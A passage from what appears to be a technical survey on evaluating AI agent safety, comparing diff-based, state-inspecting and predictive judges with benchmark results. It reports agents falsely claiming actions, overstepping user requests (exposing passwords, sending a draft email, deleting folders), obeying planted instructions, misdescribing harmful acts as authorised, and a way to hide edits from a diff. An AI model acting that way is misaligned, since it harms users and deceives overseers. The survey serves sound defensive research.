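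Finding the changes can take longer than making the clone. Aegis OS originally read every file, which took 542 milliseconds for 1,000 files. It now skips files whose size and modification time match the baseline, unless they are very recent, which takes 7 milliseconds. An agent could hide an edit by keeping the file the same size and restoring its old timestamp. This is harmless in Aegis OS, because an edit missing from the diff never reaches the live files. The same shortcut would be dangerous in a system that records changes to live files after they happen.

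### Rebuilding state from the tool log

Sometimes a designer has only the log of a past run and no snapshots. If the starting state is known and every change went through a logged tool, a program can rebuild the state by applying the successful results in order. This is called state replay. With $S_t$ for the state after call $t$ and $o_t$ for what the tool returned:

$$
S_t = \begin{cases} \text{apply}(S_{t-1}, o_t) & \text{if call } t \text{ succeeded} \\ S_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
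$$

Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, use replay to check shopping assistants. Each trial starts with an empty cart, and a simulated customer tries to buy a fixed set of products. In one trial, the agent told the customer it had added a cap and a beanie, but the log contained no matching call. The average rate of such false claims ranged from 5% to 16% across eight agents. In another trial, the final cart contained everything the customer wanted, but replay showed 28 different products in it instead of 15, including nine units of an item when the customer wanted one.

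A log is of limited use without something to compare it with. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde listed ten questions an evaluator might ask, such as whether the agent bought too much or quoted a wrong price. With only the conversation and tool calls, the evaluator would have to infer the answers to nine of them. Adding the target cart, the product catalogue and the reason the trial ended provided proper supporting evidence for seven of the ten. These counts describe the available evidence and do not measure how often a judge answers correctly. For a safety judge, the equivalent records include the backup catalogue and the list of approved recipients.

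Replay works for a shopping cart because the tools report exactly what changed, and prices and stock stayed fixed in this study. It would fail on the file server, where the log would contain an `rm` command that succeeded and returned no output. Unless the agent had listed the folder's contents earlier, the log would not show which files were deleted.

### What recorded state misses

A diff records changes, so it cannot show that an agent read something. Secret leaks made up 17% of the operations in the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed, and a leak may not change any files. Restoring a snapshot cannot undo a leak either. YoloFS therefore asks the user before the agent reads from sensitive locations. Aegis OS sends network traffic through a checkpoint that looks for passwords and keys, but Zhao acknowledges that an agent could still send out source code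 or a disguised secret through an allowed address.

A file diff won't show a sent email either, unless the mail program saves a copy in the watched area. The same applies to orders, payments and changes to cloud settings. *Planarian* (2026), a system for managing agents' state, is based on the requirement that local state, remote state and the agent's context stay consistent. If the harness restores the files but not a remote database, the environment is left in a state that never existed during the run, and a judge that reads it may draw the wrong conclusion.

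A diff misses harm that happens after the second snapshot. If an agent adds a harmful line to a script that runs every night, the diff shows the line but not the damage it will do. Aegis OS requires a person to review changes to certain files that often run automatically, such as build scripts, even if the user has approved other changes for the next hour. A harmful line in an ordinary source file can still get through and cause damage when someone runs the program.

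The timing of snapshots can also cause errors. If the first snapshot comes after a deletion, the deleted file is in neither snapshot, so the diff doesn't show that it existed. The diff also misses a file that an agent creates, uploads and deletes between snapshots, though a journal of individual operations would record it.

The watched area may also be too small. In 42% of the cases that Zhong and colleagues analysed, the harm reached beyond the project folder, into system files, personal files or stored secrets. A shadow repository limited to the project would miss those effects. It could also miss changes to password files inside the project, since people often set Git to ignore them.

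### Why a trial run may differ from the live run

The effect of a command depends on more than its text. If $S$ is the state of the environment and $x$ is everything else that affects the result, such as the time, random numbers and replies from other computers, then a command $a$ produces a new state and an output:

$$(S', o) = F(S, a, x)$$

A trial run computes $F(\hat S, a, \hat x)$, where $\hat S$ is the copied state and $\hat x$ is the conditions the copy provides. An incomplete copy changes $\hat S$, and cutting off the network changes $\hat x$. Without a network, an installation script might fail at its first download and never reach the step that overwrites the user's settings. The diff would then be empty, so the harness should mark a failed trial as inconclusive.

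The live environment can also change after the trial. *EnvOS* (2026) tests agents on tasks where the environment changes while they work, such as when a clinic session moves to another location or an insurance limit changes before the agent calculates a payment. On the file server, an employee could save a new document in `tmp_export_old` a minute after the trial, and the judge would have approved a deletion that did not include that document.

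Staging can change the agent's behaviour. Because the real files stay in place until the user commits the changes, a staged deletion frees no disk space. An agent that checks the disk afterward and finds no extra space may go on to delete other folders.

Applying the staged changes avoids the risk of a different result on a second run, but the system still has to check for changes made in the meantime. Aegis OS compares three versions of each file: the baseline, the current live file and the agent's version. It merges edits to different parts of a file and cancels the whole commit if two edits to the same lines conflict. In Zhao's tests, it caught all 10 such conflicts. Edits to different lines can also clash, for example when one agent renames a function that another agent's new code calls. An optional check that compiles the merged program caught all 10 such cases.

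This approach does not extend directly to an email or an online order, which has no real effect until the request leaves the machine. The closest equivalent is to hold the finished request, as *ClawBench* does, and let the judge read its exact contents. If the judge approves, the harness can send that request unchanged instead of asking the agent to write it again.

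## Letting the judge inspect the environment

A diff or a trial run gives the judge only the evidence that someone decided in advance to include. If the designer forgot the backup catalogue, the judge can't consult it. A judge that can inspect the environment chooses what to look at, using tools such as a command that lists a folder or a query that reads a database. This makes the judge an agent too, though its tools should be read-only.

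The main advantage of letting the judge inspect the environment is that nobody has to predict how the harm will happen. Many safety benchmarks use a script that checks for one expected effect, such as a stolen file at a particular path. The script misses the harm if the agent saves the file under another name. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, took attack tasks from the DecodingTrust-Arena benchmark and changed the route to the harm in most of them. On the tasks that gave the agent a shell, the benchmark's own scripts caught 8 of 44 confirmed harms, while an inspecting judge caught 39. The comparison favours the judge, because the researchers knew what the scripts checked for when they chose the new routes. A diff of the whole disk would also have recorded the renamed files.

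### The inspection loop

You and colleagues describe this kind of judging as a loop. In slightly adapted notation, the judge keeps notes $m_t$, and each round has three steps:

$$
q_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid m_t), \qquad o_t = \Omega(q_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = u(m_t, q_t, o_t)
$$

The judge model $\pi$ picks a check $q_t$ based on its notes, the environment returns a result $o_t$, and the judge adds that result to the notes. After $T$ rounds, the final notes $m_T$ determine the verdict $v = g(m_T)$. The starting notes $m_0$ hold the safety rules and anything else the designer supplies, and a judge without tools has to decide from these alone.

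Setia and colleagues impose an order on the loop. The judge must begin with a plan that names the possible violations, and the harness blocks its inspection tools until it has submitted one. It then investigates and records each finding as confirmed, ruled out or impossible to determine, with a reference to the evidence. On the file server, a judge that inspects the folder before the deletion might produce this record:

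| Condition that would show harm | Read-only check | Result | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The folder holds business records | List the files | 4,212 PDFs with names like `INV-2025-0001.pdf` | Confirmed |
| The folder has no backup | Search the backup catalogue | No entry | Confirmed |
| Another program is using the folder | List open files | Permission denied | Cannot determine |

The first two findings are enough to establish a violation. The judge doesn't need a trial run here, because the effect of `rm` is obvious to anyone who knows what the folder contains. The effect of a long installation script is much harder to predict by inspecting the environment, so the harness could run the script in a copy of the environment and let the judge inspect the result.

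#### Turning findings into a verdict

Either the judge model or a set of fixed rules can weigh the judge's findings. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to judge whether an agent has completed a task on a phone or computer. It first searches the device for relevant apps, folders and databases. It then writes a list of requirements, chooses checks for each one, and marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. A single reading of a stored file or database can show that a requirement is met, but two separate checks must agree before VeriCUA marks it as unmet. The agent's claim of success can prompt further checks but cannot confirm anything. VeriCUA judges the task failed if any mandatory requirement is unmet, and abstains if none is unmet but some are unknown.

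A safety judge needs a rule for checks it cannot finish. In scoring their system, Sun and colleagues count an abstention as a failed task, which is cautious when the question is whether the work got done. A safety judge that took the equivalent shortcut would treat "no harm found" as "safe" and approve actions it could not examine. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, has a better rule, which leaves the result unresolved when evidence collection fails, unless other evidence has already established harm. The benchmark also counts harm that the agent later repairs.

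#### Keeping the inspection safe and honest

A judge with a shell could damage the environment or alter the evidence. VeriCUA limits its judge to a fixed list of read commands and rejects arguments that could run anything else. It also compares fingerprints of the inspected data taken before and after each check. On Android devices, it works from a saved snapshot, so another judge can repeat the inspection on the same state.

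The material the judge reads is another risk, because outsiders can plant instructions in it. Anthropic withheld tool outputs from its first Claude Code judge for this reason, whereas a judge that inspects the environment retrieves such text deliberately. Setia and colleagues tell their judge to treat anything it retrieves as evidence and never as an instruction, but they do not measure how well this works.

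The judge can also misreport what it saw. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called Sauron, which requires the investigating model to attach a precise location to every claim. A separate component fetches the content from that location. It compares exact values mechanically and sends interpretive claims to a second model, which receives only the claim and the cited passage. A verdict can cite only claims that pass these checks. For example, if the investigator writes that an account lookup returned $200 but the record contains $250, the system rejects the claim and returns it with a reason.

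### Results on task completion

Most tests of inspecting judges ask whether an agent finished its task, not whether it caused harm. They usually report F1, which combines precision and recall:

$$
F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}
$$

It runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either component is low. It doesn't count the harmless cases that a judge correctly passes, so it can't replace the false-alarm rate.

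*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same judge models with and without tools on 155 tasks and 516 trajectories. The tasks covered web research, files and databases, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers replayed each agent's actions to rebuild the final state, so that the judge had a working environment to inspect. Tools raised F1 from 0.59 to 0.72 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.64 to 0.77 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

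The gain depended on how much the trajectory already revealed. With GPT-5 mini, tools added 0.31 on presentation tasks, where success depends on the exact position and format of items on a slide, but only 0.02 on databases. Allowing more rounds of inspection raised the score in every area Shi and colleagues tested. More reasoning between rounds helped less. GPT-5 mini scored 0.72 at low reasoning effort, 0.76 at medium and 0.74 at high.

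A better model can make up for a lack of tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.75 without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini with them. You et al. also found uneven gains when they compared five judges that carry out explicit checks, but they used benchmarks about which answer people prefer, which often have no environment to inspect.

VeriCUA's results show the value of reading stored data as well as the screen. In a test on Android phones, Sun and colleagues found that VeriCUA reached a decision on 45% of runs when it could only look at the screen, and on 82% when it could also read files and databases. It wrongly accepted 3 of 41 failed runs both times. Across three environments, VeriCUA's accuracy was 80% to 91%, compared with 72% to 78% for a judge that saw only the final screenshot. It wrongly accepted 5% to 14% of failed runs, compared with 15% to 28% for the screenshot judge. In one run, the user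 asked for one video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. Only VeriCUA detected the extra clips, by reading the phone's media store.

Some of VeriCUA's apparent errors were probably correct verdicts. Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of its 28 false acceptances on a set of desktop tasks to mistakes in the benchmark's scoring script. A designer who tests an inspecting judge against scripted labels should expect some of the labels to be wrong and check the disagreements by hand.

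Sanayei and colleagues compared five judges, all using GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 runs by a personal-assistant agent. People had labelled 2,586 criteria across these runs. F1 here measures how well the judges found the criteria the agent failed to meet.

| Judge | What it reads | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | The agent's final response | 0.65 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | State and trajectory, through tools | 0.52 | $235 |
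| Archipelago | The changes between two snapshots | 0.92 | $2,058 |
| Gandalf | State, through tools | 0.92 | $388 |
| Sauron | State and trajectory, through small queries | 0.96 | $298 |

Archipelago, which works from snapshots, matched Gandalf's accuracy at more than five times the cost. Inspection can therefore cost less than giving the judge a full record of changes, if the judge retrieves only small pieces. Agent-as-a-Judge had access to both sources and came last, so access to tools did not guarantee quality.

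In another test, on 637 faulty runs each paired with a clean counterpart, Sauron flagged 97% of the faulty runs and 2% of the clean ones. The faults included fabricated claims and shortcuts that would earn an undeserved reward. Catching these faults matters because developers want to use such judges to score agents during training.

### Looking for harm

A completion judge can take its checklist from the user's request. If the user asked for one video, the judge counts the videos. A safety judge has to generate its own checklist, because the user didn't mention the things that should not happen.

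*SCOUT* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested IRA and VAGEN, two judges that inspect the environment and were designed to assess task completion. It gave them general safety criteria and ran them on AutoElicit-Bench, a set of ordinary computer tasks that can lead an agent to do something unsafe. They were worse at detecting unsafe runs than ZeroGUI, a judge without tools that reads all the screenshots.

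SCOUT works in two stages. The first model call, without tools, reads the task and the agent's actions and lists up to eight things that could be unsafe. The second call receives that list and investigates, with up to 20 rounds of shell commands, clicks and saved screenshots. Neither call receives the agent's reasoning, because the agent's claims about safety may be wrong.

| Judge | Judge model | Tools | F1 for unsafe runs |
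|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI | GPT-5.6 Terra | No | 0.69 |
| IRA | GPT-5.6 Terra | Yes | 0.39 |
| VAGEN | GPT-5.6 Terra | Yes | 0.29 |
| VAGEN | Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | 0.42 |
| SCOUT, list and inspection in one prompt | GPT-5.6 Terra | Yes | 0.53 |
| SCOUT | GPT-5.6 Terra | Yes | 0.75 |

Asking for the list in the same prompt as the inspection lowered F1 from 0.75 to 0.53. The drop was larger with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 0.55 to 0.13. Chen, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Terra used an average of 1,642 reasoning tokens while writing the list in a separate call and 204 in the combined prompt. Adding a dummy tool to the separate call reduced the average to 1,099. They suspect that models have learned to call a tool instead of thinking when one is available.

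One of their cases resembles the file server case. A user asked an agent to make the files in a test folder and "any related parent directories" readable by everyone and writable only by their owner. The agent moved up to the user's home folder and applied the change to every file in it. The screenshots did not show which files this affected. SCOUT's list included the possibility that the change had reached sensitive files, and a search of the disk found stored passwords and browser keys that any user of the computer could now read.

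In another case, the user wanted some addresses added to a draft email and planned to send it personally, but the agent pressed Send. SCOUT inspected the live screen and found a dialog confirming that the message was being sent.

SCOUT's advantage over ZeroGUI is less certain than it appears in the table. Judges with tools need a live environment, so each assessed a fresh set of runs, while the judges without tools shared another set. The benchmark's automated evaluator, rather than people, provided the correct labels. SCOUT also beat ZeroGUI by 76% to 70% on a second benchmark, OS-Blind, but none of the tasks there can be completed safely, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms. SCOUT was weaker on sabotage because it tended to focus on outcomes and give too little weight to the agent's intent.

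Chen, Yu and colleagues also used the verdicts to correct an agent. After an unsafe run, they reset the computer and let the agent try again, up to twice, with SCOUT's objections added to its instructions. The share of final runs that were unsafe fell from 30.2% to 17.2%. That figure counts only the last attempt, so the method suits test environments where the earlier damage doesn't matter. In a preliminary trial, they used SCOUT as a gate, with up to five rounds of inspection before each action, and 19.8% of runs were unsafe.

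### The same judge with different evidence

SCOUT's results do not isolate the value of inspecting state, because the judges it compares differ in several ways. Setia and colleagues designed their study to measure that value, and their comparison is more controlled. They present their judge as the first language-model judge to inspect an environment for harm, though SCOUT does this too.

One judge received the trajectory, a second had read-only access to the environment's state, and a third had both. All three used the same definition of harm and the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in a version that reads images where the task required it. The runs came from three environments.

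| Environment | What the agent used | Runs | Harmful runs | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm | A desktop computer | 150 | 61 | People |
| DecodingTrust filesystem | A shell | 45 | 44 | A program with full access to the environment |
| DecodingTrust browser | A web browser | 75 | 22 | A program that searched the browser profile and the website |

Each environment had a single agent model, and the researchers did not repeat the judgments to see whether the verdicts were stable. The trajectory judge gave its verdict in one call, whereas the state judge could investigate over many rounds. The difference between their results therefore reflects the extra rounds of investigation as well as the extra evidence.

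The first two judges both returned a verdict on all 127 harmful runs:

| Environment | Both caught it | State judge only | Trajectory judge only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Filesystem | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Browser | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **66** | **33** | **10** | **18** |

The next table gives each judge's recall and the result of flagging a run whenever either of the two separate judges flags it. The combined judge reached no verdict on one filesystem run, which counts as a miss.

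| Environment | Trajectory judge | State judge | One judge with both | Either separate judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm (61) | 41 (67%) | 39 (64%) | 42 (69%) | 47 (77%) |
| Filesystem (44) | 30 (68%) | 39 (89%) | 40 (91%) | 41 (93%) |
| Browser (22) | 5 (23%) | 21 (95%) | 20 (91%) | 21 (95%) |
| **All (127)** | **76 (60%)** | **99 (78%)** | **102 (80%)** | **109 (86%)** |

The totals depend heavily on the mix of environments. Access to state made a very large difference in the browser but no overall difference on OS-Harm, although the state judge caught slightly fewer harms there than the trajectory judge. OS-Harm consists of recordings, so "state" there meant the text and images of past screens, plus the files that were on the computer before the agent started. The judge could not search the disk as the agent left it, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

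#### Which harms each judge missed

The trajectory judge did badly in the browser because the record of a click doesn't show what changed in the stored data. What a shell command will do is usually clear from the command itself. In one run, the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a different one. The trajectory recorded that the agent had saved a card, but only the stored data showed that the user's own card was gone. In the filesystem, the trajectory judge tended to miss harmful copies when the agent put them in an unusual place.

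The agent writes part of the trajectory and may describe a harmful action as routine or authorised. This can also mislead a judge that reads the trajectory, but not the state judge, which never sees the agent's description.

The state judge had the opposite weakness. Of the ten harms that only the trajectory judge caught, eight were OS-Harm runs in which the agent went along with an instruction it should have refused but changed little on the computer. Three of these eight involved instructions planted by an outsider. The trajectory judge caught all 12 harmful OS-Harm runs of that kind, and the state judge caught the other nine. State alone is therefore not enough to judge safety when the rules forbid attempts as well as actual damage.

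The state judge also missed a deletion because it could not tell a file that the agent had removed from one that had never existed. A snapshot from before the run would have solved this. In another run, the state judge missed a keylogger because it had not yet produced any output when the judge looked. The combined judge caught both the deletion and the keylogger.

One of the two filesystem harms that only the trajectory judge caught may be a labelling error. The agent supposedly redirected some network addresses, but all the judges that inspected the state reported that the redirects were there before the agent started.

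#### When the judge cannot decide

The state judge reached no verdict on 26 of the 75 browser runs, and the combined judge on 19. Giving the combined judge the benchmark's own inspection functions reduced its number to 12, so better tools can help. All of these abstentions were on runs where no harm occurred. In 18 of the state judge's 26 cases, it repeated the same query until the harness stopped it.

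The state judge raised no false alarms in the browser, but it decided only 27 of the 53 harmless runs and left the other 26 unresolved. If a company sent every unresolved run to a person, reviewers would have to look at almost half of the harmless ones.

### One judge or two

Setia and colleagues argue against giving a single judge all the evidence, mainly because this combined judge investigated less than the state judge. With the same budget, it made an average of 12.6 tool calls on the 150 OS-Harm runs, compared with 24.1 for the state judge. The averages for calls that gathered evidence were 7.4 and 18.5. In one browser run, the state judge found the harm, but the combined judge read the trajectory and found nothing wrong.

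However, the combined judge may not have needed as many calls. It can find in the trajectory some of the information that the state judge has to investigate, and on OS-Harm its main tool could return an action and its screen together. Setia and colleagues also write that the combined judge missed more harms than the state judge, but their counts support this only in the browser, where the combined judge missed two and the state judge missed one. In the other two environments, the combined judge caught slightly more.

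The main evidence for using two separate judges comes from OS-Harm, where together they caught 47 harms with 15 false alarms, while the combined judge caught 42 with 14. The advantage was smaller when the researchers used GPT-4.1 on half of the benchmark. Their counts for that half imply that the separate judges caught 25 of 30 harms with 8 false alarms, while the combined judge caught 23 with 6. On the filesystem and browser tasks, the number of harms caught differed by one in each case.

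Other work suggests that a combined judge can do well if it receives the trajectory in a form that doesn't discourage further inspection. Sauron never loads the whole trajectory, but fetches short extracts as needed and checks each claim against its source. When Sanayei and colleagues gave the complete trajectory to two of its rivals, both still did worse than Sauron in the paired test. SCOUT supplies the full list of actions without the agent's commentary, and writes down what to investigate before the inspection begins. Removing the list of actions reduced its F1 from 0.75 to 0.70. Neither study compares its design with a pair of separate judges on the same runs, so it is still unclear which approach works better.

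Separate judges have a practical advantage because their disagreements are visible. On OS-Harm, they agreed on 123 of 147 runs, and 15% of those shared verdicts were wrong. Flagging every run that either judge objected to, and accepting all the resulting verdicts, gave an error rate of 20%. Of the 24 runs they disagreed on, 14 were harmful, so a person who reviewed only those 24 would have found harm more than half the time. That proportion would be far lower in ordinary use, where harm is much rarer.

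### The cost of catching more

On OS-Harm, adding the state judge and counting a run as flagged if either judge flagged it raised the number of harms caught from 41 to 47 of 61 and the number of false alarms from 6 to 15 of 86. Many companies would accept the test's trade-off of nine more false alarms for six more harms caught.

The trade looks different when most runs are harmless. Let $p$ be the share of runs that are harmful. The number of extra false alarms for each extra harm caught is:

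$$
\frac{(1-p) \times \frac{15-6}{86}}{p \times \frac{47-41}{61}} \approx 1.06 \times \frac{1-p}{p}
$$

In the OS-Harm sample, $p$ is 41% and the ratio is 1.5. The ratio rises to about 10 when $p$ is 10%, and to about 52 when $p$ is 2%. The next table applies the same figures to 1,000 runs, of which 20 are harmful.

| When the system flags a run | Harms caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
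| Both judges object | 10.8 | 57 | 16% |
| The trajectory judge objects | 13.4 | 68 | 16% |
| The state judge objects | 12.8 | 160 | 7% |
| The combined judge objects | 13.8 | 160 | 8% |
| Either separate judge objects | 15.4 | 171 | 8% |

The "either" rule catches about 2 more harms than the trajectory judge alone and raises about 103 more false alarms. It is worth using only if missing one of these harms would be worse than having to review about 52 harmless runs. That could easily be true for an agent that can make large payments or delete customer records, but is unlikely for one that formats documents.

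These estimates are rough because they depend on only six additional harms and nine additional false alarms, from one judge model and one agent. The harmless runs in OS-Harm also come from tasks designed to tempt the agent into unsafe behaviour, so ordinary work would probably look less suspicious and cause fewer false alarms. In the browser test, the state judge raised recall from 23% to 95% without any false alarms among the runs it decided, so the trade-off may be much better where the trajectory reveals little. Setia and colleagues think stricter evidence requirements would reduce the false alarms by making the judge tie each suspected harm to something specific it observed.

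The inspection itself costs money and time. On OS-Harm, the averages per run were:

| Judge model | State judge | Combined judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $0.036, 148 seconds | $0.021, 94 seconds |
| GPT-4.1 | $0.507, 91 seconds | $0.272, 59 seconds |

For 1,000 runs, the state judge would cost about $36 with the cheaper model and $507 with GPT-4.1, not counting the cost of reviewing false alarms. A company using both separate judges would also have to pay for the trajectory judge. The researchers give no price for it, but a single call should add little.

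A minute or more is acceptable for checking a finished run but too slow for approving every action as it happens. Setia and colleagues suggest running their judge once over a set of test tasks to find the harms that existing scripts miss, then writing new scripts to catch them. They do not recommend the judge for continuous monitoring. The scripts cost almost nothing to run and give the same answer every time. *SABER* and OS-Sentinel, an earlier system for phone agents, already pair fixed rules with a language-model judge. For live use, a company could reserve inspection for the few actions that are both hard to reverse and hard to assess from the trajectory, such as deleting a 14-gigabyte folder that nobody has opened.

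## Predicting an action's outcome before it runs

Neither inspection nor a trial run can show how a customer will react to an unsent email. A world model can predict the reaction from a description of the current state, but the judge then has to rely on a guess.

### The procedure

A predictive gate does the same things each time the agent proposes an action:

1. **Describe the current state.** The harness collects the screen or the latest tool outputs, the recent steps and the user's request.
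2. **Predict the next state.** The world model describes what the action would change straight away.
3. **Predict later consequences.** It adds effects that would appear further on, such as a program that stops working.
4. **Compare the prediction with the safety rules.** A judge, often the same model, lists the rules that the action would break.
5. **Score and decide.** If the risk is below a threshold, the harness executes the action. Otherwise it blocks the action or returns it to the agent with an explanation.

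On the file server, a careful world model would predict that the command will permanently delete `tmp_export_old`, and note that the record does not show what the folder contains or whether a backup exists. The gate can't rule out a violation, so it returns the command and advises the agent to list the folder and search the backup catalogue. The agent then lists the folder, which is harmless, and the 4,212 invoices appear in the trajectory. Here the prediction is useful mainly because it leads the agent to collect real evidence. A world model allowed to answer only "safe" or "unsafe" would have had to guess.

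### SafePred

Chen and colleagues built SafePred for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Before a run, a language model extracts rules from safety documents and merges duplicates. It also adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's goal. At step $t$, the world model $W$ receives the following input, in slightly adapted notation:

$$x_t = (s_t, a_t, I, R, H_t, P_t)$$

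Here $s_t$ is a text version of the screen, $a_t$ the proposed action, $I$ the task, $R$ the set of rules, $H_t$ the most recent steps (at most seven in the experiments) and $P_t$ the agent's plan. The prediction and the risk score follow:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(\hat s_{t+1}, \hat z_t) &= W(x_t) \\
V_t &= W(s_t, a_t, \hat s_{t+1}, \hat z_t, R) \\
r_t &= \phi(V_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The short-term prediction $\hat s_{t+1}$ describes the visible change to the screen. The long-term prediction $\hat z_t$ describes the effect on the rest of the task, such as whether the action creates an obstacle that nobody can undo. $V_t$ is the set of broken rules, and $\phi$ is the scoring formula. The action passes if $r_t$ is no higher than the threshold $\tau$. SafePred can score several candidate actions at each step, but the experiments used one.

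A single prompt produces the predictions, the list of broken rules and the advice to the agent. This saves model calls, but no second model checks whether the prediction left out a danger.

When an action fails the check, the agent receives an explanation of what would go wrong and a suggested alternative. It then revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a maximum number of attempts. The published algorithm does not specify what happens if the last attempt also fails, so a designer has to decide. Asking a person is the safer default.

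Each extra attempt also gives the gate another chance to make a mistake. If the gate wrongly passes 5% of harmful actions and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five harmful variants gets through is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes a related problem in which a system that optimises its actions against a world model can end up favouring those whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

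#### Results on whole tasks

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on 100 OS-Harm tasks and on WASP, a set of attacks in which outsiders plant instructions on websites. The WASP percentages imply that they used 84 tasks from that set. GPT-4o was the agent, and Qwen3-Max was the world model. "Complied" means that a language-model judge found that the agent followed the safety rules.

| Guard | OS-Harm: complied | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: complied | WASP: completed |
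|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Safety rules in the agent's prompt | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The most informative comparison is with HarmonyGuard, which like SafePred used Qwen3-Max and returned corrective feedback but made no predictions. SafePred kept the agent within the rules on six more OS-Harm tasks and four more WASP tasks than HarmonyGuard did, a much smaller lead than it had over the undefended agent.

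SafePred used 1.9 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, compared with 1.2 times for HarmonyGuard. Both roughly tripled the running time. A distilled 8-billion-parameter version of SafePred reached 94% compliance on OS-Harm, though its training examples came from the same benchmark.

#### How much the prediction contributes

Chen and colleagues also had each guard label individual actions in recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. This test leaves out the advice and the second attempts.

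| Guard | Predicts outcomes | Accuracy | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | No | 78.9% | 6.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | No | 89.4% | 2.5% |
| HarmonyGuard | No | 89.5% | 5.2% |
| SafePred | Yes | 90.6% | 4.5% |

SafePred leads the next two guards by about one percentage point. Small differences per action can add up over a long run, but they are unlikely to explain its 21-point lead over HarmonyGuard in completed WASP tasks. The test is also narrow, because WASP attacks do their harm quickly and a long-term forecast can add little.

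Much of the improvement on whole tasks probably comes from the advice, which is detailed enough to help an agent complete more tasks whether or not the forecasts are any good. In one published example, the user wanted lines 2 to 10 of a file indented, but the screen showed a planted instruction to stop working, and the agent was about to give up. SafePred's world model predicted that the screen would not visibly change and the task would be left unfinished. SafePred then advised the agent to ignore the instruction, select the lines and press Tab. A judge could have caught this problem without a forecast, because the planted instruction and the agent's decision to obey it were already in the record. In another example, the advice specified which two lines of insecure code to remove and what kind of database query should replace them.

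The general rule about serving the user's goal similarly lets SafePred return an action because it is useless, such as clicking the same button over and over. Catching such actions is worthwhile, but it is different from preventing harm.

A guard can help an agent revise an action without predicting its outcome. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a guard that judges the action and the current screen, explains any block, and lets the agent propose something else. To measure how much prediction adds, a designer could run this loop with and without a predicted outcome, keeping the rules, the model and the style of advice the same.

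#### The long-term tasks

The main argument for predictive gates is that they can catch delayed harm. Chen and colleagues therefore report separate results for 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, such as insecure code or a password stored in plain text. They give SafePred's completion rate on these tasks as 35.0%, but no whole number out of 44 gives that percentage. It is the rate for all 100 tasks, which they apparently copied here by mistake, along with the 100-task figure for the share of tasks that were both completed and compliant.

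The correct number can be calculated from the other results. SafePred completed 35 tasks in total and 42.9% of the 56 short-term tasks, which is 24. That leaves 11 of the 44 long-term tasks, or 25%. The undefended agent completed 10.

| Guard | Long-term: complied (of 44) | Long-term: completed | Short-term: complied (of 56) | Short-term: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 10 | 46 | 12 |
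| General safety prompt | 44 | 1 | 51 | 15 |
| HarmonyGuard | 41 | 3 | 52 | 21 |
| SafePred | 44 | 11 | 55 | 24 |

With SafePred, the agent completed 13 extra tasks, of which 12 were short-term, and complied on 12 extra tasks, of which nine were short-term. The undefended agent already complied on 41 of the 44 long-term tasks, and a general safety prompt was enough to reach 44. With so little room for improvement, the benchmark can't establish whether long-term prediction prevents much delayed harm. SafePred preserved the agent's ability to finish the long-term tasks, while the safety prompt and HarmonyGuard did not.

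The same misplaced figures appear in Chen and colleagues' ablations, which removed one component at a time. With the corrected baseline, removing a component reduced the number of completed tasks by between one and four. Without the long-term prediction, the agent complied on 41 tasks and completed 10, the same as with no guard. This is consistent with the long-term prediction mattering, but the evidence is a difference of three violations and one completed task.

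SafePred did much worse when the developers of a rival system tested it. In *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), it flagged between 15% and 38% of unsafe runs across four benchmarks. In a live test with a GPT-5.1 agent, 20 of 48 unsafe cases ended safely with SafePred, compared with 9 without a guard. The agent completed 35 of 52 harmless tasks with SafePred and 49 without it. The setting was less favourable to SafePred, whose developers had designed it for computer screens and given it rules from each benchmark's own paper. Still, the results suggest that its 97.6% compliance on WASP may not carry over to other agents. Zhao and colleagues, who were not promoting a system of their own, found that giving predictions a larger role did not steadily improve safety.

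### What to predict

A forecast can be a paragraph about the next screen, a list of numbers, or a guess about what the agent will do next. The choice affects how much computation the forecast takes and whether a language-model judge can check it against a rule.

#### A description of the next screen

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan et al., 2026) predicts what a phone will show after a tap or a typed entry. Its model writes a short description of the next screen, because generating an image would take a lot of computation and most of the detail would be irrelevant to safety. The model then labels the action safe or unsafe and gives a reason. Another check rejects openly harmful requests before the agent starts. If either check returns "unsafe", the task ends, and the agent gets no advice or second attempt.

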